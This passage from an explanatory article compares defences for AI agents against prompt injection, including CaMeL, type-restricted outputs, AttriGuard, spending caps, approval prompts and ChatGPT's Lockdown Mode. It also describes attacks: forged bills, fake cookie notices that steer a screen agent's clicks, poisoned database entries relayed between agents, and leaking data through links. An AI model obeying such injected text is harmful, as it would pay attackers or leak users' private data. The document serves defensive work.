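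More precise rules can also help. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares rules for individual actions and arguments with those of FIDES, another system that tracks where data came from. Agents using GPT-4o completed 62.5% of tasks under the more precise rules and 33.2% under FIDES's. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan would break a rule, the planning model gets an explanation and can try again. This saves work on plans that would fail later, but it can't make the amount on a genuine bill trustworthy.

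Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect this way, because the plan must cover whatever might appear on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The paper's adapted version of CaMeL kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

It was also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, which matters for shopping agents. A plan will usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site while still following the plan. Rules about arguments help little, because a click's arguments are just a position on the screen.

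*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a later design that restricts each branch to a list of approved destinations that nothing on the screen can extend. If a task depends on a security-critical value that no trusted source can supply, the system asks the user for it before finalizing the plan. For the electricity bill, the user could supply the payee and the highest expected amount before any model reads the email.

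### Letting through only numbers and choices

CaMeL's planning model can't see what the reading model found, which makes some tasks nearly impossible, such as taking reviews into account when choosing a product. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the reading model send information back, but only as whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a sentence, so an attacker can't use them to write an instruction.

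For the electricity bill, the reading model could return the amount as a number and the payee as a choice from the user's saved payees. An attacker couldn't add a new account to the list but could still change the amount.

Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way and compared them with undefended versions:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | ASR, undefended | ASR, defended |
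|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost no performance because the deciding model needed only a few numbers or time slots from the untrusted text. A bug report is harder to condense, and the third agent fixed about a third fewer bugs when it received each bug's likely location and type but not the written explanation.

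The shopping agent scored each review from 0 to 10 for support of the product and for relevance, then used the median of each score. This prevents instructions in a review from controlling the agent, but false reviews can still affect the scores. Anyone who can post more than half of a product's reviews can set the median. The deciding model still read the rest of the product page as ordinary text, and in the attacks on AP2 the hostile text was in the merchant's product descriptions. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that false information can still mislead their agents. A developer also has to work out a suitable set of numbers and choices for each kind of task, which took considerable testing for the bug-fixing agent.

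### Asking what caused a call

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues published in March 2026, lets the agent read everything and plan as it goes. But it blocks any tool call that the agent no longer makes when the outside text is reworded to sound less like a command.

A language model rewrites the text in up to three ways. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences, changes commands into third-person statements, and weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that, according to the text, the report should be sent. In one test with GPT-4.1 mini, attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time with only the first change and never with the first two.

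AttriGuard took 32 seconds per task with Gemini, about a fifth of CaMeL's time. It usually reduced utility only slightly, but it cut Llama 3.3 70B's utility by about 20 percentage points on the travel agency tasks. Those tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and Llama's calls varied enough between runs that AttriGuard sometimes blocked legitimate ones.

Unlike CaMeL, AttriGuard offers no guarantee. The 6.6% success rate of adaptive attacks on Gemini comes from only four of 61 cases, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 16%. With Llama, the attackers succeeded in six cases (9.8%). Raising the limit on Gemini from 200 attempts per case to 500 produced no further successes.

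The AttriGuard paper also excluded 62 of the benchmark's 944 attacks as outside the defense's scope. A forged electricity bill would probably get past AttriGuard, because the rewriting keeps facts such as the account number and the user asked the agent to pay the bill.

### Simpler limits

A developer can apply several cheaper limits without redesigning the agent.

Willison considers **removing part of the lethal trifecta** (private data, untrusted text and outside communication) the only safe course for users who combine tools themselves. Splitting the three between separate agents is not enough if the agents pass text to one another. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants and passed a summary to a messaging agent. CaMeL protected each agent separately, but a hostile database entry ended up in the messaging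 agent's instructions. The messaging agent trusted those instructions and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with the separate channels. The attacks were weak by current standards, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without a defence.

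**Restricting outgoing traffic.** Software outside the agent can block connections to unapproved sites. If it covers every program on the machine, it can stop connections made by poisoned code as well as those made by a model following injected instructions. Approving a whole cloud service leaves the gap that PromptArmor found in Claude Cowork, so a stricter rule would allow only the user's own account on that service.

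**Withholding data.** An agent can't leak data it never receives. *ToolMinimize* found that telling a model to share less is unreliable, so it is safer to have ordinary software remove unnecessary details before they reach the model. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, the model that makes decisions has access to the user's calendar but never to the other person's emails, and it replies by proposing a set of times. The undefended agent, which had both the calendar and the emails in one context, leaked event details in 63% of attacked conversations.

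**Capping spending.** A $100 limit on each payment would stop the false $800 bill, whatever the email said, but an attacker could still take $1,000 in ten payments. The user therefore also needs a limit on the total, which is easiest to enforce outside the agent. A separate account or prepaid card that holds only $100 and has no overdraft limits the loss to $100, even if a poisoned component takes over the agent completely. AP2's payment mandates can record both kinds of limit.

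A user can give the agent its own new email account, which contains no old messages or password resets for an attacker to steal. But the agent then can't search the user's real inbox, and that search is often why people want an assistant.

**Allowing only known recipients.** In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved recipients reduced the share of banking tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The list had no measurable benefit in that test because both models already resisted every attack, but it might still have been worthwhile against a stronger attacker.

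### When an approval prompt protects

Most of these limits block some legitimate actions, so systems usually ask the user whether to allow a blocked action. For example, a confirmation prompt would have let the first payment in *aiAuthZ* go ahead. Such prompts protect users only if they can recognise a bad action from what is on the screen.

For the electricity bill, the prompt should show the exact amount, the account that will receive the money, whether the user has paid that account before, and that the amount and account came from an email. Ordinary software should take this information from the tool call, since a deceived model may write a misleading summary. A user who usually pays about $80 could then notice a demand for $800, but would have little chance of noticing one for $95.

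A prompt asking the user to approve a message should show the full text, every recipient, and any hidden link or image URLs. Even that wouldn't have revealed the blind copies that postmark-mcp sent.

It also helps if the system asks for the payee and a maximum amount before it reads the email, because the user then has to provide this information themselves rather than just agree afterwards to values that an attacker may have chosen.

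There is little published evidence on how readily people approve such requests. The CaMeL paper lists user fatigue as a limitation, because people who see too many prompts may start to approve them all. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in March 2025 while jet-lagged. His case shows that an expert can make this kind of mistake, but not how often people do. The main tests of CaMeL, AttriGuard and type-directed privilege separation were automated benchmarks, so they can't show how often a person would stop an attack.

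Users will find it hard to keep reading approval requests carefully when attacks are rare. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 is hostile, the user will see about one hostile request every 500 days. Asking only about new recipients or unusually large payments would leave far fewer requests to read.

### What products do by default

Products already on the market mostly use the simpler limits by default. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* listed the protections its products already had, including isolated environments for running code, monitoring, and measures to stop data from leaking through web addresses. Other defaults include the address rules for Claude's web tool, Claude Cowork's list of approved sites, and Copilot Cowork's approval prompts. When PromptArmor tested Copilot Cowork, the approval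 prompts didn't cover messages to the user's own account.

Stronger restrictions are usually optional. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* explains that ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode switches off certain tools without relying on the model's judgement. AiNews' *How OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk Labels Change ChatGPT Security* reports that web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages. The agent therefore sends no request to an attacker's server, which would also prevent it from spelling out a secret through its choice of links.

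Lockdown Mode was at first mainly for organisations, but OpenAI's June 2026 help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says some personal accounts may also have it. The page describes the mode as trading useful features for a lower risk of data theft. For instance, a stored page can't take a payment, so someone who wants an agent to shop for them would have to give up this protection while it shops.

Unlike CaMeL, none of the protections OpenAI lists commits the agent to a plan before it reads untrusted text. The test results suggest why a company might hesitate to make that the default. Customers would notice immediately if an assistant failed at a third or more of the tasks it used to complete, but most may never encounter a serious attack.
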